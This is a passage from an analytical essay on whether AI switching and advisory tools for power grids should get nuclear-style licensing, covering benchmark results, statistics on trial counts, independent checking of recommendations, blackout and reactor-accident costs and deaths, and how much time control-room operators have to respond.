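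A larger model would probably pass, since GPT-4 passed the bar exam and the US medical licensing exams years ago. Even with a higher score, uneven performance would still matter. On the 2015 exam for boiling water reactors, the untrained model did about as well as usual, but the trained model scored 11 points below its own average. The researchers attribute this to training questions that left out some of what that exam covered. A utility that looked only at the average would have missed the drop.

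In the other result, retraining raised the model's score on text questions from 47% to 78% when it worked without the handbooks, but lowered its score on questions with a diagram from 71% to 65%. There were only 136 diagram questions, so the drop could be due to chance. Still, an update could raise a model's total score while making it worse at some tasks, so a regulator couldn't rely on the total alone.

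Models also find multiple-choice questions easier than questions that require written answers. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a nonprofit research organization, had 94 specialists write more than 2,100 questions about the power industry. EPRI (2025) reported that leading models scored 83–86% on the multiple-choice version, and that average accuracy fell by 27 percentage points when they had to write their own answers. EPRI's slides for the *Open Power AI Consortium Member Representative Committee Meeting* (2025) show GPT-5 dropping from 88% to 67% and Grok 4 from 88% to 52%, both with web search. Newer models have replaced these, but EPRI's *The Power Sector’s AI Benchmarking Hub*, which the institute keeps updating, still describes written answers as harder for models than multiple choice.

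An operator with an overloaded line must decide what to do without the list of possible answers that a multiple-choice exam provides. EPRI Journal advises utilities to start with uses where errors are easy to detect and do little harm, and to keep expert review for anything that affects reliability.

### Tests on simulated grids

Simulator tests come closer to the job. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on finding dangerous double outages, in which two parts of the network fail together. The 39-bus network had 46 lines and other connections that could fail, giving 1,035 possible pairs. Each model could simulate only 80 pairs and then had to report the 20 worst.

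GPT-5.5 found 30% of the worst 20 pairs on average. A short script found 52% by ranking pairs according to how heavily loaded they already were. GPT-5.5's results also varied much more than the script's across eight versions of the network. Three smaller models reported 8% or less of the worst pairs, no better than picking at random. One of them had found more but usually failed to submit its report.

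The benchmark also counts "false-safe" conclusions, in which a model omits a dangerous case or reports a result without a simulation to support it. An ordinary exam would count such an error as one lost point, but a grid operator who wrongly believes the network is secure has no reason to act.

The same model scored almost perfectly on another benchmark published the same month. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) sets 41 engineering tasks, including switching after an outage, and uses a program that checks each answer by recomputing the physics and ignores the explanation. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex software, averaged 0.97 out of 1 on the published tasks and 0.995 on newly generated versions. Most of these tasks involve networks of only a few buses and have a known solution method, whereas Mylonas and colleagues' task was an open search with a limited budget. A regulator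 could have approved or rejected GPT-5.5 depending on which test it chose.

Trashchenkov also found that the open model GLM-4.6 averaged 0.78 in one agent program and 0.44 in another. A license would therefore have to cover the model together with the program that runs it.

The examiner can also be wrong. On one task, three AI agents correctly located a fault in the same section of a line, but the grading program marked them all wrong because it modeled the fault indicators incorrectly. The program's built-in checks missed the error because the reference answer came from the same code. A licensing body that graded models automatically would need someone independent to check the grader.

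Some grid-control agents aren't language models. Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026), in *Learning to Run Power Networks*, used methods from AlphaZero, the game-playing program, to train an agent to keep a 14-bus network running by switching. The network stayed up for 98.4% of the simulated period on average, compared with 10.5% without intervention.

An AI system's score in ordinary scenarios is a poor guide to its performance in harder ones. *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) tested agents on a 14-bus network. The agent that did best in ordinary scenarios lasted about 7,850 time steps on average, but only about 920 when an opponent attacked the network. A license based on the ordinary scenarios would have reflected the agent's performance only on ordinary days, when operators need the least help.

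### How many trials would be enough?

Suppose that the regulator skips the exam and simply runs the switching tool many times. If the tool fails with probability *p* on each use, the chance that it gets through *n* independent uses without failing is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below *p*, the regulator needs a run of successes so long that a tool with failure rate *p* would have at most a 5% chance of managing it:

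(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05

Solving for *n* gives ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*), which is about 3/*p* when *p* is small. By this rule, a perfect score on a 50-question exam shows only that the failure rate on questions of that kind is below about 6%.

Operators would presumably want a more reliable tool than that. To show that it fails less than once in 10,000 uses, the regulator would need about 30,000 trials without a failure. A control room that used the tool 50 times a day would take 600 days to collect them. If the tool failed once, the regulator would need about 47,000 trials in total, which would add nearly a year. Even at one failure in 10,000 uses, that control room would get a bad recommendation about every 200 days.

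Retraining makes this worse because the trials are evidence only about the version tested. If the vendor updates the model in the tenth month, the count of trials strictly has to start again. In practice, a regulator might accept some of the old evidence, but it would need a reason to believe the update hadn't changed the relevant behavior.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent, but the network at 2:05 p.m. is nearly the same as it was at 2:00 p.m., and a tool that handles one will almost certainly handle the other. If the 50 uses on a given day all pose much the same problem, 600 days provide closer to 600 independent trials than to 30,000. By the same rule, 600 trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is below one in 200.

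The trials must also resemble the conditions in which people will rely on the tool. Two mild years could pass without a storm or heat wave that would expose a flaw. A simulator can generate 30,000 varied cases quickly, and regulators should use one, but the result depends on whether it includes the right cases. The simulator used to train the Three Mile Island operators left out the combination of readings that later misled them.

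This is why nuclear software review relies on evidence about design and process as well as test results. Reviewers want to know what the system must do, how its parts do it, who checked the work, and what happens when something breaks. Muhlheim and colleagues describe NRC licensing reviews as judging a design against safety goals using accident analyses, and they expect the ability to verify and validate results to be "paramount" for AI. Some properties hardly need testing once a reviewer has seen the design. If a few lines of ordinary code prevent the switching tool from recommending more than three lines at once, an engineer can check that limit by reading the code instead of waiting 600 days.

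Nobody can read the learned part of the tool in the same way.

### Alrich's objection

Tom Alrich, a consultant who writes about grid cybersecurity, considers this a reason to keep AI away from the controls altogether. In a February 2026 Energy Central post, *Why not let AI operate the power grid?*, he describes a discussion among several well-known people in grid security, whom he doesn't name, about how NERC's cybersecurity standards could allow AI in systems that monitor or control the grid. As Alrich tells it, they wanted something like a rewrite of CIP-004, the standard on vetting and training staff. An AI agent could then count as a person who had passed the background check and taken the training, and could have full electronic access.

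Alrich argues that people accept a risky technology only if they can assess the risk before using it and trust the supplier to fix serious problems, or at least to warn them about any it can't fix. Alrich thinks language models meet neither condition. A model's internal relationships between words are too complex for anyone to read, so nobody can establish in advance that an agent controlling a line will never disconnect it in response to an emergency that doesn't exist. And when a model misbehaves, the supplier can only add a control to block that particular behavior, which may come back in a slightly different form.

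Alrich concludes that a language model can never be definitively audited or fixed, and so should never control a system that operates or monitors the grid. In another post, Alrich argues that relays and programmable controllers, which behave deterministically, should make such decisions.

Alrich's standard of "100% certainty" is too high, because the grid has never had that from anything. Relays sometimes disconnect lines they should have left alone, and people make switching errors. Alrich's examples of AI causing harm are also weak evidence about grids. Nearly all of them came from asking Google's AI, and they include an offensive chatbot, invented legal cases and a fatal self-driving car crash.

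The point about repair is harder to answer. After a relay misoperates, an engineer can usually find the wrong setting, correct it, and explain why the same fault won't recur. If a language model recommends opening the wrong line, the vendor can retrain it and show that it now gets that case right. But Hwang and colleagues' diagram questions suggest that this doesn't establish how the retraining affected other cases. A background check and a training course wouldn't help with this, so Alrich is surely right to reject the CIP-004 idea, at least as the post describes it.

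Alrich has no objection to the switching tool in this section's example. According to the post, a model that advises an authorized person who then acts poses no problem under the cybersecurity standards, and none for risk management unless the person does whatever the AI says. That exception is large, because even an operator who isn't especially naive may well stop checking a tool after seeing it give good advice 500 times.

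### Knuckey's four requirements

Knuckey, the RTO Insider columnist, is more hopeful about tools that meet the column's four requirements: consistent answers, structured knowledge that experts have checked, the ability to say "I don't know," and traceable reasoning.

These properties would make a tool easier to license, but not all of them affect whether its answers are correct. Hwang and colleagues set their model to answer each question the same way every time, and it still got one question in five wrong. Consistency is useful mainly because it lets an investigator reproduce a failure.

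A tool that indicated when it could not answer would be more valuable, but this is harder to achieve. Yuriy Yuzifovich of GlobalLogic, one of the technology companies in the column, told Knuckey that systems that look up answers in a company's own documents are usually right, but "when it doesn't [get it right], you don't know when." A regulator could test for this by including cases that the tool has no basis for answering and counting how often it answers anyway.

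Traceability is also limited, because knowing which document a tool retrieved doesn't prove that its answer was based on that document. Hwang and colleagues couldn't tell whether their model's answer came from a handbook passage or from what it learned in training.

Knuckey also describes a demonstration that suggests a way around some of this. An operator told a substation's AI system to open a disconnector, a switch that isolates equipment. The system rejected the command because a circuit breaker had to open first. No programmer had written that rule. The software had extracted it from the utility's operating procedure. The software could still extract another rule incorrectly, but an engineer can read, test and correct an explicit rule, which Alrich says nobody can do with a language model.

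### Checking the recommendation instead of the model

The same approach works for switching. Chehade and Zhu's model has to write its plan in a fixed format, and ordinary software then rejects any plan that names an unavailable line or opens too many lines. If several attempts fail, the system can default to taking no action. These limits restrict the model to a small, known set of recommendations, even though its reasoning remains opaque.

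A power-flow simulation can then check whether the plan would work. *Machine learning-guided real-time AC optimal transmission switching* (2026) describes a system in which a learned model picks promising lines to open, in this case to reduce generation costs, and an exact solver tests each proposal. The learned model therefore doesn't have to guarantee that its proposals are feasible. The whole search finishes within 50 seconds.

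Language models can also work this way. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) presents GridDebugAgent, which tries repairs in a simulator. In one example, it disconnected a line, found that the voltage at two buses had risen above the limit, and needed two rounds to fix the problem.

An independent check also reduces the number of trials needed. Suppose 300 clean trials show that the tool recommends a bad plan less than 1% of the time. The regulator gives the checker 300 bad plans of the kind the tool produces, and it catches them all, so it probably misses fewer than 1%. Together, these results suggest that a bad plan reaches the operator less than about once in 10,000 uses, and they take 600 trials instead of 30,000.

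The saving is real only if the checker has accurate data. If the data show an open breaker as closed, the tool will plan for the wrong network, and the simulation will approve the plan based on the same error. What the checker can catch also depends on the type of simulation. The simplified version that Mylonas and colleagues used ignores voltage, and a standard power-flow calculation describes the network after it has settled, not the disturbance before that. A checker also can't test a plan that the tool never proposed, so it doesn't help when the tool overlooks a dangerous double outage, as GPT-5.5 usually did.

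Even so, this answers much of Alrich's objection. A regulator doesn't need to understand how a model arrived at a plan if separate software that engineers can audit establishes that the plan is safe. The case for approval is much weaker where no such check exists, for example when a tool summarizes a confusing set of alarms and gives the operator a probable diagnosis.

Nobody can fully audit a human operator. People often can't say exactly why they noticed one alarm and overlooked another, and their explanations afterward may be partly guesswork. The NRC still licenses operators based on how they perform in exams and simulators, and relies on procedures, colleagues and automatic shutdown systems to guard against their mistakes.

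Human operators differ from one another, and that offers some protection. At Davis-Besse, one supervisor diagnosed the same valve problem that the crew at Three Mile Island later failed to diagnose in time. If 20 utilities bought the same AI switching tool, any flaw in it would be in all 20 control rooms, and a regulator that withdrew its approval would have to take the tool away from all of them at once.

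## Is a blackout as serious as a reactor accident?

Blackouts kill more people than official counts suggest, while radiation killed very few people, if any, at Three Mile Island and Fukushima, the two accidents most relevant to US reactors. But a reactor accident can empty towns for years, whereas a blackout usually ends within days and contaminates nothing. The objection that a flaw in 20 control rooms would do too little harm to justify nuclear rigor on the grid is therefore partly right.

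### Deaths

The accident at Three Mile Island had no detectable health effects on workers or the public, according to the NRC. Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant released far more radiation after an earthquake and tsunami in March 2011, when three reactors melted down. Ten years later, the UN's scientific committee on radiation knew of no documented harm to residents' health directly attributable to that radiation (UN Information Service, 2021). The committee also thought any future cancers from the accident were unlikely to be discernible. Japan's government has accepted one plant worker's death from lung cancer as related to radiation.

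The evacuation was much deadlier. More than 150,000 people had to leave their homes. *Implications of the evacuation of hospitalized patients in a nuclear emergency* reports that more than 50 hospital patients died during or soon after the move, from causes such as kidney failure and hypothermia, because it interrupted their care. *Was the Risk from Nursing-Home Evacuation after the Fukushima Accident Higher than the Radiation Risk?* reports that by 2015, Fukushima Prefecture had recorded more than 1,700 deaths indirectly related to the disaster. The official count has since passed 2,300.

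These totals are uncertain. A local committee certifies a "disaster-related death" if the physical toll of evacuation made an illness or injury worse. In *Symposium on evacuation and shelter-in-place strategies in nuclear disasters*, the surgeon Toyoaki Sawano calls this a legal term rather than a medical one and notes that committees have no uniform standard. Some of the dead had fled the earthquake and tsunami as well as the reactors.

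Blackouts kill in similar ways, through cold and interrupted medical care. The blackout of August 14, 2003 hit an area with about 50 million people in the northeastern and midwestern United States and Ontario, according to the *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) by the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force. Anderson and Bell (2012) estimated that New York City alone had about 90 more deaths than would normally be expected. Accidental deaths rose by 122% (95% confidence interval 28% to 287%), and deaths from disease rose by 25% (12% to 41%).

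The Texas outages of February 2021 were worse. A winter storm disabled power plants and cut the gas supply, and more than 4.5 million people lost power, some for up to four days, according to FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021). Texas eventually counted 246 deaths from the storm and the outages. Of these, 161 people died of cold, 25 of existing illnesses that got worse, 22 on hazardous roads, 19 of carbon monoxide poisoning, 10 in fires, and nine from falls and similar injuries (Insurance Journal, 2022).

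The official death count from the 2021 Texas blackout almost certainly misses many people. Julius Gonzales, aged 80, drove to a dialysis appointment, found the clinic closed because it had no power, and died early the next morning in a mobile home that had also lost power. His death certificate listed cardiovascular disease. BuzzFeed News, which reported the case, estimated 702 excess deaths in the worst week, with a range of 426 to 978. HPPR's *Texas has an official death count from the 2021 blackout* (2022) reports that the economist Ariel Karlinsky later estimated 814.

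It is hard to say how many of these people would have survived the same cold with the power on. The road deaths might well have happened anyway. Neighboring states had bad weather but kept their power, and their deaths didn't spike, so Karlinsky attributes most of the Texas excess to the outage. *Winter Storm Uri, Mortality, and Health Care Use of Nursing Home Residents* found slightly higher mortality in the 231 Texas nursing homes that reported losing power or water than in those that didn't, but it can't separate the effects of the two losses.

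The blackout in mainland Spain and Portugal on April 28, 2025 better shows the effect of losing power by itself, because the weather was mild. Officials reported eight deaths. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) estimated 167 excess deaths in Spain over three days, with a range of 28 to 300, and found no clear excess in Portugal. *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) had earlier estimated 147 for Spain, but its range of −35 to 330 includes zero. Over the full week, Konstantinoudis and Riou found no clear excess in Spain either, possibly because some of the people who died were so frail that they would have died within days anyway.

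The Texas outages caused more deaths than Three Mile Island. Fukushima caused roughly two to nine times as many deaths as the Texas outages, depending on which counts one compares.

### Money, duration and recovery

The economic cost estimates below don't all measure the same thing. The 2003 figure comes from the Task Force. The Texas figure, which covers direct and indirect losses, comes from Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas analysts cited by FERC and NERC. The investment bank RBC made the Iberian estimate almost immediately after the blackout. The Three Mile Island figure covers only the cleanup, while the Fukushima figure, a 2016 Japanese government estimate, includes compensation, decontamination and dismantling the reactors.

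| Event | Estimated cost | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Northeast blackout, 2003 | $4–10 billion in the US | Up to 4 days in the US; more than a week of rolling blackouts in parts of Ontario |
| Texas outages, 2021 | $80–130 billion | Up to 4 days |
| Iberian blackout, 2025 | €2.25–4.5 billion | About 10 hours for many people; full supply the next morning |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | About $1 billion | More than a decade of cleanup |
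| Fukushima, 2011 | About ¥21.5 trillion (roughly $190 billion) | Some areas still closed; decades of dismantling ahead |

The upper estimate for Texas is more than half the cost of Fukushima, but such estimates depend heavily on method. *Assessing the Sensitivities of Input–Output Methods* calculated the indirect production losses from the Texas outages using several methods. From the same estimate of household interruptions, one method gave $83.8 million and another gave $4.46 billion.

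The strongest argument that a blackout is less serious than a reactor accident is that recovery is easier. Most of the network survives a blackout and operators can restart it, whereas a reactor accident can leave a town under an evacuation order. But a blackout can also last a long time. At one point in February 2021, Texas operators had nine minutes to keep about 17,000 megawatts of generation from disconnecting, a loss that could have blacked out the state's entire grid. ERCOT officials said afterward that recovery might have taken weeks or months.

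Large parts of Puerto Rico had no power for months after Hurricane Maria in 2017. BuzzFeed News reports that the official death toll is now 2,975, more than the number of evacuation deaths at Fukushima. The hurricane itself did much of the damage, so the outage can't account for all of those deaths.

### How each system contains a mistake

A reactor has several barriers between its fuel and the public: the metal tubes around the fuel, the steel vessel and pipes that hold the coolant, and the containment building. If certain readings pass their limits, an automatic system inserts the control rods and stops the chain reaction within seconds. The fuel still gives off heat, so cooling has to continue.

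At Three Mile Island, the operators cut back the emergency cooling, but the containment building kept nearly all the radioactive material inside. At Fukushima, the automatic shutdown worked, but the tsunami then disabled cooling at several reactors by flooding the backup generators that powered it.

The grid's basic protection is the N-1 rule, which requires operators to run the network so that it can survive the loss of any one element, including the most important line or generator. After losing one, they must adjust the network to survive another loss. In 2003, NERC gave them at most 30 minutes to do this. Operators run a few areas, such as some dense cities, to withstand two losses at once.

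Some protective relays on the grid cut off faulty lines, and others disconnect blocks of customers if the grid's frequency falls too far. Relays usually keep a fault small, but they can spread one. In November 1965, a relay in Ontario disconnected one of five lines because the flow had exceeded a setting that the operators didn't know about. The power shifted to the other four lines, which all disconnected within 2.5 seconds, and the blackout affected 30 million people.

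Automatic protection can also be designed for the wrong emergency. In the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, relays disconnected customers as designed but couldn't stop the collapse. The problem was excessive voltage, and disconnecting customers leaves lines lightly loaded, which tends to push voltage up. The European transmission operators' association, ENTSO-E, published *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), which also found that many generators' protection settings departed from the requirements or didn't suit the system's needs.

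### When an AI error would get through

Suppose an AI tool wrongly recommends opening a line and the operator agrees. If the network met the N-1 rule beforehand, it should survive, just as it would if lightning had disconnected the same line. The operator would then have to fix the problem, but there would probably be no blackout.

The rule offers much less protection against a "false-safe" report, because operators who believe the system is secure don't prepare for another loss. Ordinary software and missing studies have already caused this mistake. In 2003, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, failed without its operators noticing, so they didn't realize they were losing lines. Before the western blackout of August 1996, operators didn't know for about an hour that their system was insecure, because nobody had run new studies after the first lines failed.

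A tool in active control could also defeat the rule by opening several lines before anyone intervened. According to the Task Force, power systems can withstand one or two failures but are fragile when there are more, unless operators readjust the system between failures.

Control centers that use the same tool can also make the same mistake at the same time. Suppose that on a very hot afternoon, each of three neighboring control centers has a 1% chance of relying on a false report that its network is secure. If the errors are independent, the chance that all three make the mistake is 0.01³, or one in a million. If they use the same tool and one error in ten comes from a flaw that affects all three, the chance rises to about 0.1 × 0.01, or one in 1,000.

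Reliability engineers call that one-in-ten share the beta factor. Both that share and the 1% are hypothetical, but even if only one error in 100 were shared, a joint failure would be about 100 times more likely than with independent errors. Neighboring control centers are supposed to notice each other's problems, and they are less likely to do so if they all make the same error.

Even without AI, the grid already has some risk of many machines failing together. Texas nearly lost 17,000 megawatts from many separate generators, whose relays would have disconnected them in response to the same low frequency. Buying AI tools from different vendors would reduce the risk, though perhaps not by much if the vendors had trained them on similar data.

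### An expected-loss comparison

One way to combine the frequency and severity of accidents is to multiply frequency by cost. The inputs below are rough, and most are assumptions.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of large blackouts | One every 8 years | Five blackouts in the Task Force's history, 1965–2003, affected at least 5 million people |
| Cost of a large blackout | $7 billion | Assumption, from the middle of the US range for 2003 |
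| Number of US reactors | 100 | Rounded |
| Frequency of a major radiation release | One per 100,000 years of operation per reactor | Assumption |
| Cost of a major release | $200 billion | Assumption, based on Fukushima |

With 100 reactors, a major release would happen about once in 1,000 years. The expected annual losses are therefore:

Blackouts: $7 billion ÷ 8 = $875 million

Reactor accidents: $200 billion ÷ 1,000 = $200 million

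By this measure, blackouts are more than four times as costly as reactor accidents. The ratio hardly changes if we also assume a cost of $10 million per death and use Anderson and Bell's figures of 90 deaths for a blackout and 2,300 for a major release.

But many people would rather have 28 ordinary disasters over several centuries than one that costs as much as all of them together. A huge loss can overwhelm insurers, hospitals and governments that could cope with smaller ones. To give rare catastrophes extra weight, suppose that a loss *k* times as large as the $7 billion blackout counts as *k*^1.5 times as bad. A loss four times as large then counts eight times as much. The reactor accident is about 28.6 times as large, so it counts about 153 times as much:

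153 × $7 billion ÷ 1,000 = about $1.07 billion

The blackout figure stays at $875 million, so reactor accidents now rank first. The order changes at an exponent of about 1.44. The exponent expresses how much worse people consider a concentrated loss, so the right value can't be calculated from the data.

The frequency of reactor accidents matters just as much. Chernobyl and Fukushima are the two major releases in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide, or about one per 10,000 reactor-years. At that rate, the expected loss from US reactors would be $2 billion a year, more than the loss from blackouts even without extra weight. The rate is probably too high for US plants, since the Chernobyl reactor had no Western-style containment building and plants have changed since both accidents. The blackout frequency may also be too high, because the period counted begins and ends with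 a blackout.

Including the Texas blackout would reverse the result. One such event every 50 years, at $105 billion each, would add $2.1 billion a year to the cost of blackouts, which would then rank first with or without the extra weight. But it makes sense to leave Texas out when judging AI tools, because FERC and NERC traced about 75% of the generator outages and other failures to freezing equipment or fuel problems, which no software license would have prevented.

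Most of the $875 million has nothing to do with AI either. If faulty tools contributed to one large blackout in 20, which is purely an assumption, the expected loss from those blackouts would be about $44 million a year. Even perfect licensing couldn't save more than that, unless shared tools made blackouts larger or more frequent than in the past.

### Learning from failures or preventing them

Grid regulators can investigate failures and change the rules, because blackouts are more common than meltdowns and the grid usually recovers. Nuclear regulators can't wait for a series of meltdowns to find out which designs are unsafe. After the 2003 blackout, the Task Force's main recommendation was to make reliability standards mandatory, and Congress provided for this in 2005. A single operator can learn even faster. On July 2, 1996, a line in Idaho sagged into a tree, a relay wrongly disconnected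 a parallel line, and about 2 million people across the West lost power. When similar conditions returned the next day, an operator manually cut power to some customers and contained the disturbance.

This is a good argument for letting utilities try tools whose errors are small and easy to see. The argument is weaker when nobody acts on the lessons. The 2021 outages were part of the fourth cold-weather event in ten years to threaten the US grid. FERC and NERC had repeatedly recommended that generators prepare for winter, but 26 generating units in ERCOT's territory had no winter plan. Across the affected region, 81% of the freeze-related outages happened at temperatures the units were supposed to withstand.

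The argument for approval in advance rests on the largest outages. An outage that kills hundreds of people is a terrible way to discover a software flaw, especially one that a regulator could have found by testing. Very large outages are rare, but the Task Force points out that they are more common than a normal distribution would predict. Approval in advance seems justified for a tool that several control centers use to determine whether their networks are secure, or that can open many lines by itself, even though a blackout is easier to recover from than the Fukushima accident.

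Most grid tools today are far from either extreme. If a maintenance tool ranks a worn transformer too low, the transformer may fail, but the N-1 rule already requires operators to be ready for that.

Forecast errors are usually manageable, but not always. On July 6, 1999, demand on the PJM system in the mid-Atlantic states ran about 5,000 megawatts above the forecast. PJM imported another 5,000 megawatts, used every emergency procedure except manually disconnecting customers, and barely avoided a voltage collapse.

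## Does the grid leave time for nuclear-style supervision?

PJM's operators could still find more power in July 1999 because demand on a hot day climbs over hours. Other grid emergencies are over in less than two minutes. Another objection to the nuclear model is therefore that system operators, unlike reactor operators, often don't have time to think.

The grid can collapse faster than anyone can react. Some reactor faults also develop too fast for people to handle, so nuclear designers make the first response automatic.

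### How long reactors wait for their operators

When a pipe breaks or a pump stops, automatic systems shut the reactor down and start emergency cooling. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997) explains that designers made most safety systems automatic and the agency approved limited operator actions in only a few cases. When engineers calculate whether a plant would survive an accident, they assume the operators take no useful action for a set period.

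In the UK that period is about 30 minutes, according to *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), the Office for Nuclear Regulation's guide for its inspectors. The period starts when the operators get an indication that the plant needs protection. Western European regulators also use 30 minutes but count from the fault. International guidance suggests 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 for actions elsewhere on the site.

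The US standard has allowed shorter times. *A Study of Time Response for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2014) gives the figures from the standard's 1994 edition, which were based on measurements of crews in simulators. In the table, *n* is the number of separate manipulations the operator must make.

| Expected frequency of the event at one reactor | Minutes to diagnose | Minutes to act | Total for one manipulation |
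|---|---|---|---|
| At least once in 10 years | 5 | 1 + *n* | 7 |
| Once in 10 to 100 years | 10 | 3 + *n* | 14 |
| Once in 100 to 1 million years | 20 | 5 + *n* | 26 |

Rarer events get more time because operators are less likely to recognize them. These figures are open to question, and in 1995 the NRC's advisory committee opposed using the standard to settle the agency's policy because the NRC could not give the committee the technical basis to review. The current edition, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), covers how a plant should calculate, validate and track the time its operators need.

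Operators may act earlier than the analysis assumes. Under ONR's principles, they should be able to start a safety system but not cancel a correct automatic action. The crew at Three Mile Island cancelled one when it cut back the emergency cooling.

Operators wait because people make more mistakes in a hurry. NRC's *Item B-17* reports that, for a 1982 calculation, the agency's staff assumed automatic safety controls would fail about once in 10,000 demands, and trained operators once in 100 during the stressful early period and once in 1,000 later. The staff described the uncertainties as very large, so these numbers are best read as an informed guess about how the three failure rates rank.

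A nuclear plant has to show that its operators can act quickly enough. In 1996 the Salem plant in New Jersey changed its procedure for switching emergency cooling to a new water source, and assumed that operators would have 11.3 minutes to do it after a small leak. The NRC found too little evidence that they could do this in time in the worst case, when a valve failed to close automatically. The plant's simulator couldn't reproduce that failure, and its crew tests had left out the extra steps the failure would require. The plant needed the NRC's approval before putting the change into effect.

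### The grid's faster clocks

Grid protection starts much sooner. The times below are typical for the first three rows, while the last two are limits in NERC's standards.

| Process | Time | What responds |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnecting a line with a fault | About 0.1 second | Relays and circuit breakers |
| Slowing a fall in frequency after a generator fails | Seconds | Controls on other generators |
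| Bringing frequency back toward normal | Seconds to minutes | Automatic signals from control centers |
| Restoring balance after the sudden loss of a large generator | Normally 15 minutes | Operators and automatic controls |
| Correcting a breach of an Interconnection Reliability Operating Limit | At most 30 minutes | Mainly operators |

The last row covers the most dangerous overloads, which system operators must correct within 30 minutes. The similar nuclear figure is the time a reactor has to survive without help from its operators, also about 30 minutes. In the time they have, system operators must notice the problem, work out the cause, perhaps phone a neighboring control center, and wait for generators to change their output. If diagnosis and action took the 26 minutes that the US nuclear standard allowed for a rare event, the network would have four minutes left to respond.

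System operators also usually have more than one task at a time. *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2021), a report for the US Department of Energy, describes linked tasks that have different deadlines and sometimes must be done in a particular order. A major disturbance can set off hundreds or thousands of alarms while operators are trying to work out that order.

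### Ohio, August 14, 2003

The 2003 blackout had a slow beginning and a fast end. The times here are from the US-Canadian task force that investigated it.

| Time (p.m.) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:14 | FirstEnergy's alarm software stops working, and the operators don't notice |
| 2:32 | A neighboring utility phones about a line that briefly disconnected, but FirstEnergy's operator has no alarm for it |
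| 3:05 | A major line sags into a tree and disconnects while carrying less than half its rated load |
| 3:32 | A second major line disconnects |
| 3:41 | A third disconnects, and smaller lines around Akron begin to overload and fail |
| 4:06 | The Sammis–Star line disconnects and the cascade begins |
| 4:13 | The cascade is essentially over |

FirstEnergy's operators had almost two hours between the alarm failure and the start of the cascade, and a person could have acted at several points. The 2:32 phone call gave them reason to ask why the screen showed nothing. At 3:08 computer staff restarted a failed server but didn't check with the operators that the alarms were working again. Even after the third line failed, operators had more than 20 minutes left. The task force concluded that disconnecting about 1,500 megawatts of customers around Cleveland and Akron before Sammis–Star failed might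 have prevented the wider blackout.

Nobody gave that order because nobody in the control room understood how serious the situation was. By 4:06 it was too late to work out a plan, and relays determined what happened over the next seven minutes.

Supervision failed in 2003 because operators lacked information, not because they lacked time. Requiring a person to approve each action would have changed nothing, because FirstEnergy's software wasn't proposing any actions. An independent program that alerted operators when the main alarm system stopped working might have helped a great deal.

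### Spain and Portugal, April 28, 2025

The Iberian blackout is the better case for the objection. It was a failure of voltage control, which depends on reactive power. This is the part of an alternating current's power that moves back and forth between pieces of equipment without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage. Transmission networks use shunt reactors for this, which are large coils unrelated to nuclear reactors.

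The timeline combines ENTSO-E's presentation of the European expert panel's findings with *Anatomy of a Blackout*, Power Magazine's account of the panel's final report.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10:30 a.m. | Voltage in Spain starts to vary noticeably but stays within limits |
| 12:03–12:08 p.m. | Power on the Iberian network swings back and forth |
| 12:19–12:22 | A second, slower swing involves much of the European grid |
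| 12:32:00 | Voltage begins to rise at many points in Spain |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, taking 355 megawatts of generation with it |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 megawatts disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces disconnect, a further 928 megawatts |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
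| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |

The collapse took 24 seconds from the first disconnection in the table to the separation from France. Each plant that disconnected had been absorbing reactive power, so its loss raised the voltage further and caused the next plant to disconnect.

People did have chances to act earlier. A generating unit in Andalusia became unavailable the evening before the blackout, and another unit replaced it overnight. *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025) reports that Spain's grid operator checked the system's security that morning and decided it didn't need a replacement for the rest of the day. That decision may have been reasonable given the information available, but people had time to reconsider it.

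During the two swings, operators in Spain and France reduced the power flow between the countries and connected extra lines, which calmed the swings and raised the voltage. Spanish operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors while the voltage was low. They could have connected more reactors during the next ten minutes or so, but the voltages on their screens gave them little reason to hurry. Even when the Granada transformer disconnected, the voltage on its transmission side was 417.9 kilovolts, well below Spain's upper limit of 435.

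By then operators couldn't catch up. About 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected at 12:32, and staff had to switch in the rest by hand, which took longer than the collapse. The panel recommended automating the switching. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, argued that its reactors had worked correctly and couldn't replace the continuous voltage control that power plants were supposed to provide. Red Eléctrica has an obvious interest in saying so, but the panel also found that several large conventional plants had provided less voltage control than they should have.

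More time might not have been enough, because an operator with half an hour to spare could still have missed the cause. *Iberian blackout* (Bialek, 2026) attributes the collapse directly to a previously overlooked interaction between the swings and voltage stability.

### Approving the tool and approving each action

A regulator's review of a tool takes place months before an emergency, as it does for a reactor's automatic shutdown system. The blackouts therefore don't support the claim that a regulator can't review a tool before a utility uses it, which is one of two things people may mean when they say the grid moves too fast for nuclear-style supervision.

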